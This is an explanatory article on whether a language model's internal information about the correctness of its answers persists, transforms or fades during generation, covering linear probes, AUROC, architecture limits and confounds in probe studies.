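# What happens to a language model's information about its own correctness when it generates text

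## The question and the terms needed to ask it

A large language model answers a question by producing text one fragment at a time, and computes many intermediate numbers along the way that users don't see. A simple classifier trained on those numbers can often predict whether the answer will be right, sometimes before the model has produced the first word. The predictions are far from perfect but better than guessing, so the numbers must contain some information about whether the model's answer is correct.

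It is harder to say what happens to this information while the model writes. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such classifiers do at successive points of an answer in seven models of modest size. In one model the score fell from 0.66 just before the answer to 0.58 four tokens in, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Another model showed a smaller but statistically significant fall, and the other five showed no significant fall. A fall might mean that the information is gone, or that it has moved or changed in a way these classifiers miss. In other cases the score does not fall, but the model still approves its wrong answer when someone asks about it.

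### From the prompt to the answer

One question in TriviaQA, a public collection of trivia questions that much of this research relies on, asks for the collective name of the four holy books of Hinduism. The right answer is the Vedas. Before the model processes the text, software splits it into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the prompt is the question followed by "Answer:", and the model replies "The Vedas" and starts a new line. The position of the colon, the last token of the prompt, is called the *pre-answer position*. The answer's tokens might be "The", "Ved" and "as". The line break is the first token after the completed answer, and its position is called the *post-answer position*.

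At every position the model builds up a list of numbers in stages, known as layers. The list as it stands after a given layer is a *hidden state*: the vector of numbers that the model holds at one layer and one token position. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, write the hidden state at position $t$ after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{att}_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{ffn}_t^{(\ell)}$$

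Each layer adds two terms to the output of the layer below. The feed-forward term (ffn) is computed separately at each position. The attention term (att) is a weighted mixture of information from the current position and earlier ones, never later ones, and the model computes the weights anew for each text. Attention allows the state at the colon to depend on the word "Hindu" several tokens earlier.

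After the top layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. At the colon, "The" might get 0.6, with the remaining 0.4 spread over thousands of other tokens. Under *greedy decoding*, the model always emits the most probable token, so the same prompt always gets the same answer. Under sampling, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Either way, the model takes the chosen token as input and repeats the computation for the next position. Attention reads stored results for the earlier positions from the *key-value cache*, so the model doesn't have to recompute them.

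The hidden state at the colon therefore exists before the model has chosen any answer token. The hidden state at the line break can depend on the question and the whole answer, but not on anything that comes later. So a researcher can paste a finished answer into the prompt and get the same hidden state after it as if the model had generated the answer, as Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) point out in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*

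### Probes and how to score them

A single hidden state contains too many numbers to inspect by eye. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses 29 hidden states for each of 784 questions, all from just before the first answer token, and each hidden state has 2,048 numbers. A *linear probe* reduces a hidden state to one score by multiplying each number by a fixed weight and adding the results. Training the probe sets these weights using examples with known outcomes and leaves the language model unchanged.

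Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, use about the simplest version there is. They record the hidden state at the end of each question, let the model answer, and mark the answer. Then they average the hidden states of the questions that the model got right ($\mu_{\text{true}}$) and of those it got wrong ($\mu_{\text{false}}$). The difference between the averages, $w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$, is a direction, and the score of a new question is how far its hidden state $h$ lies along it:

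$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)^{\top} w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages. A few hundred labelled questions are enough to get a usable direction.

The usual measure of such a score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the score ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Suppose a probe gives three correct answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones 0.6 and 0.2. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

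Halving all five scores leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, but anyone who had decided to trust answers scoring above 0.5 would no longer trust any of them. A score can therefore separate right answers from wrong ones quite well and still lead to bad decisions if the cut-off is in the wrong place.

When a given kind of probe predicts correctness better than chance, correctness is *decodable* from the hidden states. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) warn in *Cognitive Dissonance* that a probe's success or failure does not show whether the model uses the information. It is also not obvious what a successful probe has detected. On one set of logic problems in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a few crude measures of difficulty, such as prompt length, predicted correctness on new data better than every pre-answer probe.

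### Forecast and verdict

"Will the model get this right?" and "is this answer right?" are different questions, and the literature runs them together more often than it should. A *forecast* is information about how likely the model is to answer a question correctly, before a particular answer exists. A *verdict* is information about whether one particular completed answer is correct. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, put the difference in terms of what each probability takes as given:

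$$\text{forecast: } P(c=1 \mid x) \qquad\qquad \text{verdict: } P(c=1 \mid x, z, \hat{y})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $z$ is any reasoning the model writes out, $\hat{y}$ is its answer, and $c$ equals 1 if the answer is correct.

Suppose a model answers the Vedas question thirty times, with sampling, and gets it right twenty times. The ideal forecast is 2/3 for every run, while the ideal verdict is 1 for the twenty right answers and 0 for the ten wrong ones. Even a perfect forecast therefore cannot rank the right answers above the wrong ones within this question, so its AUROC there is 0.5, although it might do very well across many questions of varying difficulty. This difference is easy to miss under greedy decoding, which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use, as do many others, because each question then has a single answer. The forecast and the verdict have the same label to predict, and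 they differ only in the information available in the hidden state.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, measured both quantities in models of up to 52 billion parameters from the AI company Anthropic. Their verdict measure, P(True), is the probability the model gives to "(A) True" when it is shown a question with its own proposed answer and asked to choose between "(A) True" and "(B) False". Without worked examples in the prompt, these probabilities were close to 50 percent and poorly calibrated, meaning that they did not match how often the answers were right. Adding examples helped, and on short-answer tasks so did first showing the model several of its own alternative answers.

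Their forecast measure is P(IK), for "I know". The researchers sampled thirty answers to each question and trained an added output, read at the last token of the question, to predict the share that was correct. On new TriviaQA questions, the largest model distinguished the questions it mostly got right from the rest with an AUROC of 0.864. With the same trivia training, its AUROC on mathematical word problems was only 0.624. These results show that a model can learn to forecast its own success. Because the training adjusted the whole model along with the added output, they don't show that a simple probe could have read the forecast from the model's hidden states before training.

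Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained only the classifier, a small neural network rather than a linear probe. They fed 6,084 true and false statements on six topics to two language models with about seven billion parameters each, recorded the hidden states, and always tested the classifier on a topic absent from its training data. Average accuracy at the best layer was 71 percent for OPT-6.7b and 83 percent for LLaMA 2. Asking OPT-6.7b directly whether the statements were true, with a few examples in the prompt, gave about 54 percent accuracy.

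These are verdicts, though mostly on sentences the researchers supplied. On 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b wrote, the classifier's accuracy at the best layer was 64 percent, and it labeled too many sentences true. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.88 increased accuracy to 71 percent, so part of the weakness came from the threshold rather than the hidden states.

Both lines of work have continued into 2026. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) applies P(True) to Claude Sonnet 5, and Liu, Tang and Tung still use Azaria and Mitchell's classifier as a baseline. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) trains linear probes in the same models before and after the answer.

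### Consumption, transformation, obscuring

The three accounts of what happens in between are worth stating strictly, because loosely stated they can each absorb any result.

*Consumption* is the claim that information the model held before answering can no longer be recovered from what it can still read. The claim has a strict and a weak sense. In the strict sense, the information is absent from the current hidden states, the cache and the text so far, so any predictor that recovers it from one of these refutes the strict claim. Because the cache keeps a record of earlier positions, the strict claim is unlikely to hold even before any testing.

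Weak consumption means that only the later hidden states have lost the information, while the earlier ones may still carry it. A fresh probe trained at the post-answer position would refute this if it predicted the model's success rate on the question as well as the pre-answer probe did. A probe that instead predicts whether this particular answer is right has found a verdict, which doesn't show whether the forecast survives. If the fresh probe fails, the result supports weak consumption only for probes of its kind. It is evidence of a loss of *usable information*, the information that a specified class of predictors can extract, and a more flexible predictor might still find the forecast.

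*Transformation* means that the information survives in another form, place or direction, or becomes information about another target. For example, a forecast about the Vedas question might feed into a verdict on the answer "The Vedas". A claim of transformation is testable only if it names the new form and shows that it derives from the old one, since "another form, somewhere" would fit any result. If the old probe works unchanged on the later states, the information has not been transformed. If altering the early hidden state leaves the later signal unchanged, the model has worked out a new judgement from the question and the answer without using the old information.

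On the *obscuring* account, the information survives in readable form, but a threshold, a competing signal or the written answer keeps it out of the output. If so, a probe must still be able to read the information when the model gives its output, and removing the obstacle must improve that output. If shifting the threshold or hiding the written answer doesn't make the model's judgements more accurate, that obstacle was not what kept the information out.

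More than one account could be right, even within a single answer. For example, the forecast could fade from later hidden states, while a verdict forms but does not reach the output.

### What depends on the answer

This question matters most directly to anyone who wants to use a probe to warn of likely errors. If the forecast fades from later hidden states, it is best read at the colon, before the model answers. That is also the most convenient time, because the system can still look something up or decline to answer. If the better signal is a verdict that forms only once the answer exists, an early reading will be less accurate.

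It also matters for the common practice of asking a model to check its own work. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, answered some 7,200 TriviaQA questions and then judged each answer. It got 75.5 percent right, and it approved 98 percent of its correct answers and 68 percent of its wrong ones. A rejection was therefore strong evidence of an error, since about five in six rejected answers were wrong, but an approval was only weak evidence that an answer was right, lowering the chance of an error from about 25 percent to 18.

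The 68 percent approval rate by itself fits either account, but the remedy depends on which is true. If the model can no longer access any information that marks those answers as wrong, rephrasing the question won't help, and only an outside check, such as a search or a second model, can catch the errors. If the information is available but the model is too likely to say "yes", a different threshold might catch many of the same errors.

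## What generating a token can and cannot do to stored information

Whether a model can lose access to something it computed before answering depends first on its architecture. For a standard transformer, we can work out much of this from how it generates a single token.

### One step of generation

At the colon in the Vedas prompt, the model gets its token probabilities by multiplying the top layer's hidden state by a fixed matrix, which gives one number per token (the *logits*), and rescaling these numbers with a function called softmax. Suppose it picks "The". At the next position the model looks up the vector that it always uses for "The" and starts again from the bottom layer. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, write this loop as

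$$h_t^{(L)} \to p_t \to x_{t+1} \to h_{t+1}^{(0)}$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $p_t$ the list of probabilities, $x_{t+1}$ the chosen token and $h_{t+1}^{(0)}$ its vector.

Feeding a generated token back into the model passes on very little information. "The" enters the next step as the same vector whether its probability was 0.6 or 0.99, and that vector doesn't record which token came second. Tirosh and colleagues put the limit at about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, since $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$. Anything else that later positions get from the position that generated "The" has to come through attention.

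*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) relies on *causal masking*, the rule that attention never looks ahead, to define the problem of working back from states to text. Because of this rule, neither adding "The" after the colon nor writing the rest of the answer can change the state at the colon. In a transformer with full attention, the key-value cache keeps its record of that state for as long as the text continues, so writing an answer cannot erase the model's forecast. At most, the model can stop using the forecast by giving the colon an attention weight close to zero at later positions.

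Late positions can still draw on the prompt's stored states. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) showed this with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The researchers gave the model a prompt such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", but wrote the start of its reply themselves, with words like "Haggis is". After replying, the model had to report whether someone else had written the beginning. It gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 in the five subject areas tested. The researchers then replaced the cached states of the prompt with those of a prompt that asked for haggis by name, and left the states of the reply alone. The probability dropped below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. The swap worked even when they made it after the reply was complete, so states from before the answer remained readable after it and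 changed the output. However, the information concerned a topic, not the model's chance of being right, and the later positions may simply have retrieved the question.

### Writing an answer and reading the same answer

Causal masking also explains why a pasted-in answer leaves the same hidden states as a generated one. Let $F$ be the function the trained network computes from a token sequence to the hidden states at every layer and position. When the model writes an answer, each step adds the states for one new position without changing the earlier ones, so after token $t$ the states are $F(x_1,\dots,x_t)$. When someone pastes the same tokens into the prompt, the network computes all the positions together and produces the same $F(x_1,\dots,x_t)$. $F$ takes only the tokens as input, not who chose them or the random draw that picked them.

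Generating an answer affects the hidden states only by putting the answer's tokens in the text. Ordinary training relies on this. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) explains that the model learns to predict each token from a supplied correct text, and in use the same function runs on the model's own output.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, applies the point to a guessing game. A model is asked to choose a secret number between 1 and 10, reply only "DONE", and reveal the number after a few turns of questions. If decoding is greedy until the reveal, every run has the same tokens and therefore the same states. If the model then samples its final answer and gives 7 in one run and 3 in another, neither number can have been a choice stored earlier in that run. For the same reason, the state at the colon cannot distinguish runs that answer the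 Vedas question correctly from runs that don't.

The equivalence holds only when the token sequences are identical. The same words can be split into different tokens, and moving text from the model's turn to the user's changes the marker tokens around it. Even with identical tokens, computing many positions together rounds slightly differently from computing them one by one, which occasionally changes which token is chosen when two are nearly tied.

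G. and Lindsey found that each of five instruction-tuned models was less uncertain about the next token in its own replies than in replies by the other four. This is compatible with the points above, because they measured the effect by running the models over finished texts, so it also appears when a model only reads. They trace part of it to an internal representation of how unexpected the latest token was. Pushing Llama's hidden states towards "unexpected" made its next prediction more uncertain, and pushing them the other way made it less uncertain. A model's own text tends to consist of tokens to which it assigns high probability, and it can detect this from the tokens alone.

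### How depth limits what later positions can read

The cache has one restriction, which is that layer $\ell$ at a new position receives earlier positions only as they stood after layer $\ell-1$. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) calls the cached results "depth-frozen". A result from layer $\ell$ persists, but only layers above $\ell$ can read it, and the top layer's output is never cached.

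Suppose a model has 32 layers, and information about correctness first appears at the colon in the output of layer 28. At the next position, layers 1 to 28 receive the colon's state from before the information appeared, so layer 29 is the first that can read it. Later positions can therefore use the forecast only in layers 29 to 32, whether to check it against the finished answer or to let it influence a "yes" or "no". If the information first appeared in the output of layer 32, no later position could read it at all. It could affect later positions only by influencing the choice of "The", which the model might well have chosen anyway.

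A probe on layer 20 at the line break therefore cannot detect anything that came from the layer-28 result at the colon, except through the answer's tokens. It might still detect information about correctness, because the lower layers can process the question again at the new position, this time with the answer, but that would be a new computation even if it gave the same result. Finding a signal at layer 28 before the answer and none at layer 20 after it would not be evidence of loss, because the colon's result could not have reached that layer.

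Language models are known to make errors on two-step questions, such as naming the mother of a book's author, when they complete the first step too late. Tirosh and colleagues cite earlier work by Biran and colleagues in which a model identified the intermediate person (here, the author) in layers too high for the second step. Feeding the late result back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66 percent of these failures.

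Models without the restriction give some idea of how much it limits ordinary ones. Tirosh and colleagues built one that receives the probabilities of the most likely tokens from the previous step along with the chosen token. They tested two-layer versions on tracking successive reorderings of five objects. An ordinary transformer with eight times the usual training handled sequences of up to 6 reorderings and performed at chance from 12 onwards. A version with the feedback, trained one step at a time, solved every length in its training range, up to 16. Wang and colleagues feed back the whole top-layer state, and their models with a billion parameters matched or came close to ordinary ones trained on roughly 1.5 times as much text. So the top layer holds information that the next step could use but ordinary models discard. Neither group tested whether this includes information about correctness.

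The restriction may be fairly mild for information about correctness. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* found that a correctness probe worked best near the middle of the 28-layer Qwen3-1.7B, so many higher layers can read the result. But the probe that distinguished upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers kept improving up to the last layer, whose output later positions never receive.

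### Information in principle and usable information

Let $Q$ be the question, $A$ the answer, and $C$ whether the answer is correct. The mutual information $I(C;Q)$ is the number of bits by which the question reduces uncertainty about $C$. By the chain rule,

$$I(C;Q,A) = I(C;Q) + I(C;A \mid Q) \;\geq\; I(C;Q)$$

because the last term, what the answer adds for someone who already has the question, cannot be negative. Under greedy decoding it is zero. The question then fixes the answer, and a predictor with no limits on its knowledge or computation could work out from the question alone whether the model will be right.

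The inequality is about texts, while a probe reads a single hidden state, but in principle that state retains all the information in the text. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard transformer, for all but a vanishingly small set of parameter values, no two different inputs give exactly the same final state at the last token. The paper also reports billions of comparisons between states in six language models, which found no two alike. The state at the line break therefore identifies the question and the answer together, so it must contain at least as much information about correctness as the state at the colon.

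The theorem offers only limited reassurance. It assumes exact arithmetic, and Nikolaou and colleagues note that quantization, which stores numbers with fewer digits, can make two inputs produce the same state. Their method for recovering the text also needs the states at every position, and they leave an efficient method that uses only the last state to future work. A linear probe is far less powerful than either method.

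Usable information, then, can fall from one position to the next. It can also rise without any new input. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* tested a small model on whether conclusions followed from their premises. Linear probes on the first four layers scored AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.60, but by layer 16 they reached about 0.95. The model had received no new input between those layers. It had changed the information into a form that a linear probe can read, and later layers or positions can undo that change.

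Roy and colleagues found that a linear probe's score fell from 0.66 to 0.58 four tokens into an answer. If the model has full attention, the state that gave 0.66 is still in the cache up to its last layer, and the fall means that a linear probe can get less from the newer state.

Comparing AUROCs before and after an answer has a further difficulty, because a forecast and a verdict have different ceilings. Suppose a model samples its answers, and gets half of all questions right 90 percent of the time and the other half 30 percent of the time. A perfect forecast gives every question in the easier half a score of 0.9 and every question in the harder half 0.3. Overall 60 percent of answers are right. Of the right answers, 75 percent (0.45 out of 0.60) come from the easier half, and of the wrong ones 87.5 percent (0.35 out of 0.40) come from the harder half. In a random pair of a right and a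 wrong answer, the right one has the higher score with probability $0.75 \times 0.875 = 0.65625$. The two scores are tied with probability $0.75 \times 0.125 + 0.25 \times 0.875 = 0.3125$, and a tie counts as half. So

$$\text{AUROC} = 0.65625 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.3125) = 0.8125$$

and no probe can do better before the answer exists. A perfect verdict reaches 1.0. In bits, the question supplies about 0.30 of the 0.97 bits of uncertainty about correctness, and the answer supplies the remaining 0.68 (the figures are rounded).

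A probe's score might rise from 0.81 at the colon before the answer to 0.85 at the line break after it, even if the model has lost much of its information about whether it would answer correctly, because it has gained some information about whether the answer it wrote is correct. Random sampling limits how well even a perfect forecast can score, but with greedy decoding such a forecast could also reach 1.0.

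### Architectures that can lose information outright

Strict consumption becomes possible once a model has no complete cache. *Recurrent* models replace the cache with a state of fixed size that they update at every token. In Mamba, the best-known recent family, the update inside each layer is

$$s_t = e^{\Delta_t \mathbf{A}}\, s_{t-1} + \Delta_t \mathbf{B}_t\, x_t$$

in the form given by Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*. Here $s$ is the state, $x_t$ the layer's input for the new token, $\mathbf{A}$ sets how fast old content decays, and $\mathbf{B}_t$ sets how the new token enters. The gate $\Delta_t$ depends on the token. For a single component with $\mathbf{A} = -1$, a token with $\Delta_t = 0.1$ leaves about 90 percent of the old value in place, and a token with $\Delta_t = 3$ leaves 5 percent. The model has no stored copy of the earlier state to go back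 to. A state of fixed size and finite precision can also distinguish only so many histories, so over a long enough text some loss is unavoidable.

Information can also be missing from such a state because the model did not write it in strongly enough. Yarden and colleagues gave two Mamba models a name, then a phone book, and asked for that person's number. Because the name came first, the models could have ignored every other entry, yet accuracy fell as the phone book grew. Putting a marker word before the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books. Leaving out the marker but copying in the gate values from the marked version, at only the ten tokens of the number, also more than doubled accuracy. Amplifying the original gates at those tokens made accuracy nearly perfect, so the state had room for the number. Depth was part of the problem. Without the marker, a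 probe could not easily tell the right entry from the others until nearly ten layers in, and the gates took several more layers to reflect the difference.

The closest measurement to a correctness probe in a recurrent model comes from Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024). In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, they trained versions of Mamba to answer wrongly when the prompt contained "Bob" and correctly when it contained "Alice". Linear probes trained on easy "Alice" questions still predicted the correct label on hard "Bob" questions, with AUROCs above 0.7. These probes read the hidden states passed between layers, not the recurrent state, and they predicted the right answer to the question rather than whether the model would answer correctly. No published study seems to have trained correctness probes before and after the answer in a recurrent model. It is unknown whether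 such models lose the forecast, and a matched comparison with a transformer would be one way to find out.

*Sliding-window attention* is an intermediate case. Each layer reads only the latest $W$ positions, and the cache drops older ones. Information from a dropped position can remain available if a later position has already copied it. Each copy uses one layer and moves the information at most $W-1$ positions, so after $L$ layers it can have moved at most $L(W-1)$ positions, or 16,352 tokens with 32 layers and a window of 512.

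DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, tested how much of this reach models use. They gave five open models a secret code followed by filler text, kept only the latest 512 positions in the cache, and asked the models to pick the code from four candidates, so guessing gives 25 percent. The table shows accuracy at the first position that could no longer access the code's own cached state, and accuracy eight tokens later in a variant with a longer introduction to the code.

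| Model | Code just out of reach | Eight tokens further, longer introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32% | near chance |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47% | near chance |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 100% | 96% |

The two models that did best, Mistral and Muse Glimmer, have sliding windows in their original design. This suggests that training with sliding windows may teach a model to pass information along, though two models are weak evidence. In the Qwen models, the code was soon almost entirely lost. A forecast at the colon could also be lost during long reasoning, but is unlikely to be lost during a short trivia answer, which ends long before the colon leaves the window. Muse Glimmer, as Meta built it, also has a full-attention layer after every three sliding-window layers, so it would normally keep direct access to the colon in those full-attention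 layers.

Some systems delete a model's written reasoning after it has answered, or compact a long conversation into a summary. If the system then recomputes the hidden states from the remaining text, the new states depend only on those tokens, because writing and reading are equivalent. Any information the tokens don't determine is lost. If the question remains, the model can compute a forecast again, but evidence of a mistake that appeared only in the deleted reasoning is lost unless the answer or summary reflects it. The closest measurement comes from a control condition in which DeLise and Cromelin discarded the cache and recomputed the last 512 tokens from the text. When the code was one token outside that stretch, average accuracy was 24.4 percent, no better than guessing, although all five models scored 100 percent with the old cache.

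### Models that revise their tokens

*Diffusion language models* predict tokens throughout the answer at once instead of writing from left to right. *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that starts from the prompt and a row of masks. At each step the model predicts all the masked tokens, keeps some of the predictions and masks the rest again, often the ones with the lowest confidence. A kept token usually stays fixed unless the decoding scheme allows it to be masked again. Attention runs in both directions, with no causal mask to keep the state at the colon unchanged, so that state changes as the answer fills in. The prompt is still there, so the model could in principle recompute the original state, but ordinary decoding has no step that does so.

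Li and colleagues recorded when LLaDA-8B, an open diffusion model, first had the right answer to grade-school maths problems as its top prediction. This happened within the first half of the generation steps for 24.2 percent of problems when the model re-masked its least confident predictions, and for 97.2 percent when it re-masked predictions at random. They counted only problems where the final output contained the right answer, so the figures don't measure how often a right answer appeared and then vanished, which is what matters for whether generation consumes stored information.

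Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, trained linear probes on six diffusion models that write code. The probes ranked programs that passed their tests above programs that failed, and each model's best AUROC was between about 0.68 and 0.82. All comparisons were between attempts at the same problem, so a prediction based only on the problem would score 0.5, and the probes must have detected something about the particular program. In a closer test of one model, DiffuCoder-7B, the probe was hardly better than the model's own confidence in its tokens (0.842 against 0.838, on only 19 problems). Pushing that model's hidden states in the "passing" direction while it could still change the code didn't help. It solved 14 of 30 tasks, against 15 without the push. The DiffuCoder probe used hidden states from the last step, so it is not known whether the signal was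 present earlier, when more of the program could still change.

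## What a correctness probe may be reading

DiffuCoder-7B's confidence in its own tokens ranked its programs by correctness almost as well as a probe on its hidden states did. Many studies similarly find that a signal available without access to the model's internal states predicts correctness about as well as a probe. This complicates any claim that the model loses information about its own correctness. If a probe mainly detects hard questions, its score can fall from one position to the next because the later states represent the question less directly, even if that information is unchanged.

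### Building and testing a probe

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) has Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 attempt 444 programming tasks and labels each task by whether the model's first program passes automatic tests. It passes for 40.1 percent of the tasks. For each task, Di Cicco records the hidden state, a list of 2,560 numbers, at the last prompt token after each of the top eight layers.

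Training then takes three steps. The first rescales the 2,560 numbers so that they all have the same average and spread. The second, principal component analysis, replaces them with a smaller set of combinations that keeps 95 percent of their variation. The third, logistic regression, chooses weights $w$ and a constant $b$ to minimise

$$\sum_i \mathrm{loss}\big(y_i,\; w^{\top} z_i + b\big) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

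where $z_i$ is the processed hidden state for task $i$, $y_i$ is its label, and the loss is largest for confident mistakes. The last term penalises large weights, which is known as *regularisation*. Without some limit of this kind, a classifier with 2,560 weights could fit the 355 training tasks perfectly even if the labels were random.

For that reason, only the score on the remaining fifth of the tasks counts. The choice of layer can't use these test tasks either, because the best of eight layers will score well on them partly by luck. Di Cicco picks the layer and the strength of the penalty by subdividing the training tasks, and repeats the whole procedure over 50 random splits, getting an average AUROC of 0.881. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues took the simpler precaution of setting aside 10,000 TriviaQA questions just for choosing the layer.

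Random splitting can still inflate results when one question contributes several examples, because some may end up in the training data and others in the test data. Kirin (2026) reports in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* that this inflated some of his earlier results. Another of his probes, which compared two candidate answers, had learned to prefer whichever came first, and the better answer always came first in the test.

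### Errors in the labels

A probe learns to predict whether an answer was graded correct, which may differ from whether it was correct. Suppose a question asks for a film by a prolific director, and the list of accepted answers contains only three of the director's films. The grader will mark many right answers to questions of this type wrong, and a probe can predict those grades by recognising the type of question. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) found this problem in commonly used error-prediction datasets. It also describes a simpler shortcut. Error rates differ between subject areas, so a probe can beat guessing just by recognising the subject.

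Using another language model as the grader introduces different errors. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compared seven such judges with human labels. When prompted to decide whether an answer was faithful to a short reference answer, the judges often failed answers for containing information that the reference didn't mention. Most judges made this error much less often when the prompt distinguished between information missing from the reference and information contradicted by it.

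Sometimes the correctness label depends on the token limit. Kirin first gave his model 224 tokens for each grade-school maths problem, and 60.6 percent of its answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2 percent of the answers that reached a final number were correct. A probe trained on the first set of labels would partly predict which solutions run long. Di Cicco's results also changed between versions of the paper. In an earlier version, with the same model and number of tasks, only 15.8 percent of first attempts passed, and prompt length alone predicted success with an AUROC of about 0.75, compared with 0.657 in the current version.

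*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that grading errors can raise a probe's AUROC, not just lower it, when the same bias affects both the labels and the probe's output. Suppose that half of a model's answers are long, and that long and short answers are each right 50 percent of the time. If the grader wrongly fails 40 percent of the right long answers and makes no other errors, it passes 50 percent of the short answers and 30 percent of the long ones. A probe that simply ranks short answers above long ones then has an AUROC of about 0.60, whereas accurate labels would give 0.50. More data graded the same way would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

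### Clues in the question

A pre-answer probe can use any feature of the question that correlates with success. The best evidence that such probes find more than the quirks of one dataset comes from Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues. They trained probes on TriviaQA in six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then tested them on other kinds of question. For comparison, they trained a classifier on a numerical summary of the question's text, produced by a separate OpenAI model without access to the six models' hidden states. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

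| Test questions | Probe on hidden states | Classifier on question text |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (same as training) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| A notable person's birth year | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On TriviaQA, the text classifier did better than the probe in five of the six models, so a probe's good score there is not evidence of self-knowledge. The probe did better only on other kinds of questions. It transferred well to questions about cities and birth years, and to sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", where the text classifier was sometimes worse than guessing.

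Neither method could predict success on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take several steps. The direction learned from trivia failed there, but the hidden states might still contain information that predicts success, because a probe trained and tested on the same dataset did reasonably well on all the datasets. Directions learned from the smaller datasets were also mostly at right angles to one another, which suggests that some of them depend on cues specific to one dataset.

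The highest and lowest scores suggest what the trivia direction measures. In Mistral 7B, the right answers with the highest scores were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One of the lowest-scoring wrong answers was "I don't know", and questions that led to such replies generally scored lowest. The researchers had counted these replies as errors when training the probe, so it partly predicts when the model will decline to answer. The probe may also track how famous a person is. That signal would transfer from trivia to birth years, and other models could pick it up too, since fame is a fact about the world.

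A stricter test is to compare the probe with a predictor that is given the known confounds. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* did this with three categories of question, where the share of correct answers ranged from 19.5 to 62.2 percent. Across all questions, the probe was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best predictor based on the prompt. Within single categories, the difference ranged from −2.5 to +3.0 points, and results varied by more than that between test splits. The paper suggests that correctness may be harder to find than refusal because correctness also depends on the world, while refusal is the model's own decision and so has to be encoded in its late hidden states.

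Di Cicco instead removes a confound from the hidden states. Longer prompts tend to describe harder programming tasks, so the probe might only be detecting length. For each of the 2,560 numbers, he fits a straight line that predicts its value from the number of tokens in the prompt, and keeps only the part that the line doesn't explain:

$$\tilde h_{i,d} = h_{i,d} - (\hat\alpha_d + \hat\beta_d\, n_i)$$

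Here $h_{i,d}$ is number $d$ in the hidden state for task $i$, $n_i$ is the prompt's length, and $\hat\alpha_d$ and $\hat\beta_d$ are estimated from the training tasks alone. A new probe on these remainders scores 0.842, compared with 0.881 before.

A straight-line fit can't remove a curved relationship, so some information about length may remain. It can't explain much of the 0.842, though, because three classifiers that were more flexible but used only length also scored no higher than 0.657. Difficulty is a bigger worry, because Di Cicco removed only length. The tasks come in easy, medium and hard tiers, so a probe that only recognised hard programming problems could still do well.

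### Clues in the answer

After a model has written an answer, the answer's form can also indicate whether it is correct. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* had small models write the conclusion that follows from a set of premises. It compared probes on the hidden states with a classifier that used ten visible features of the answer, such as its length, format and whether it was complete.

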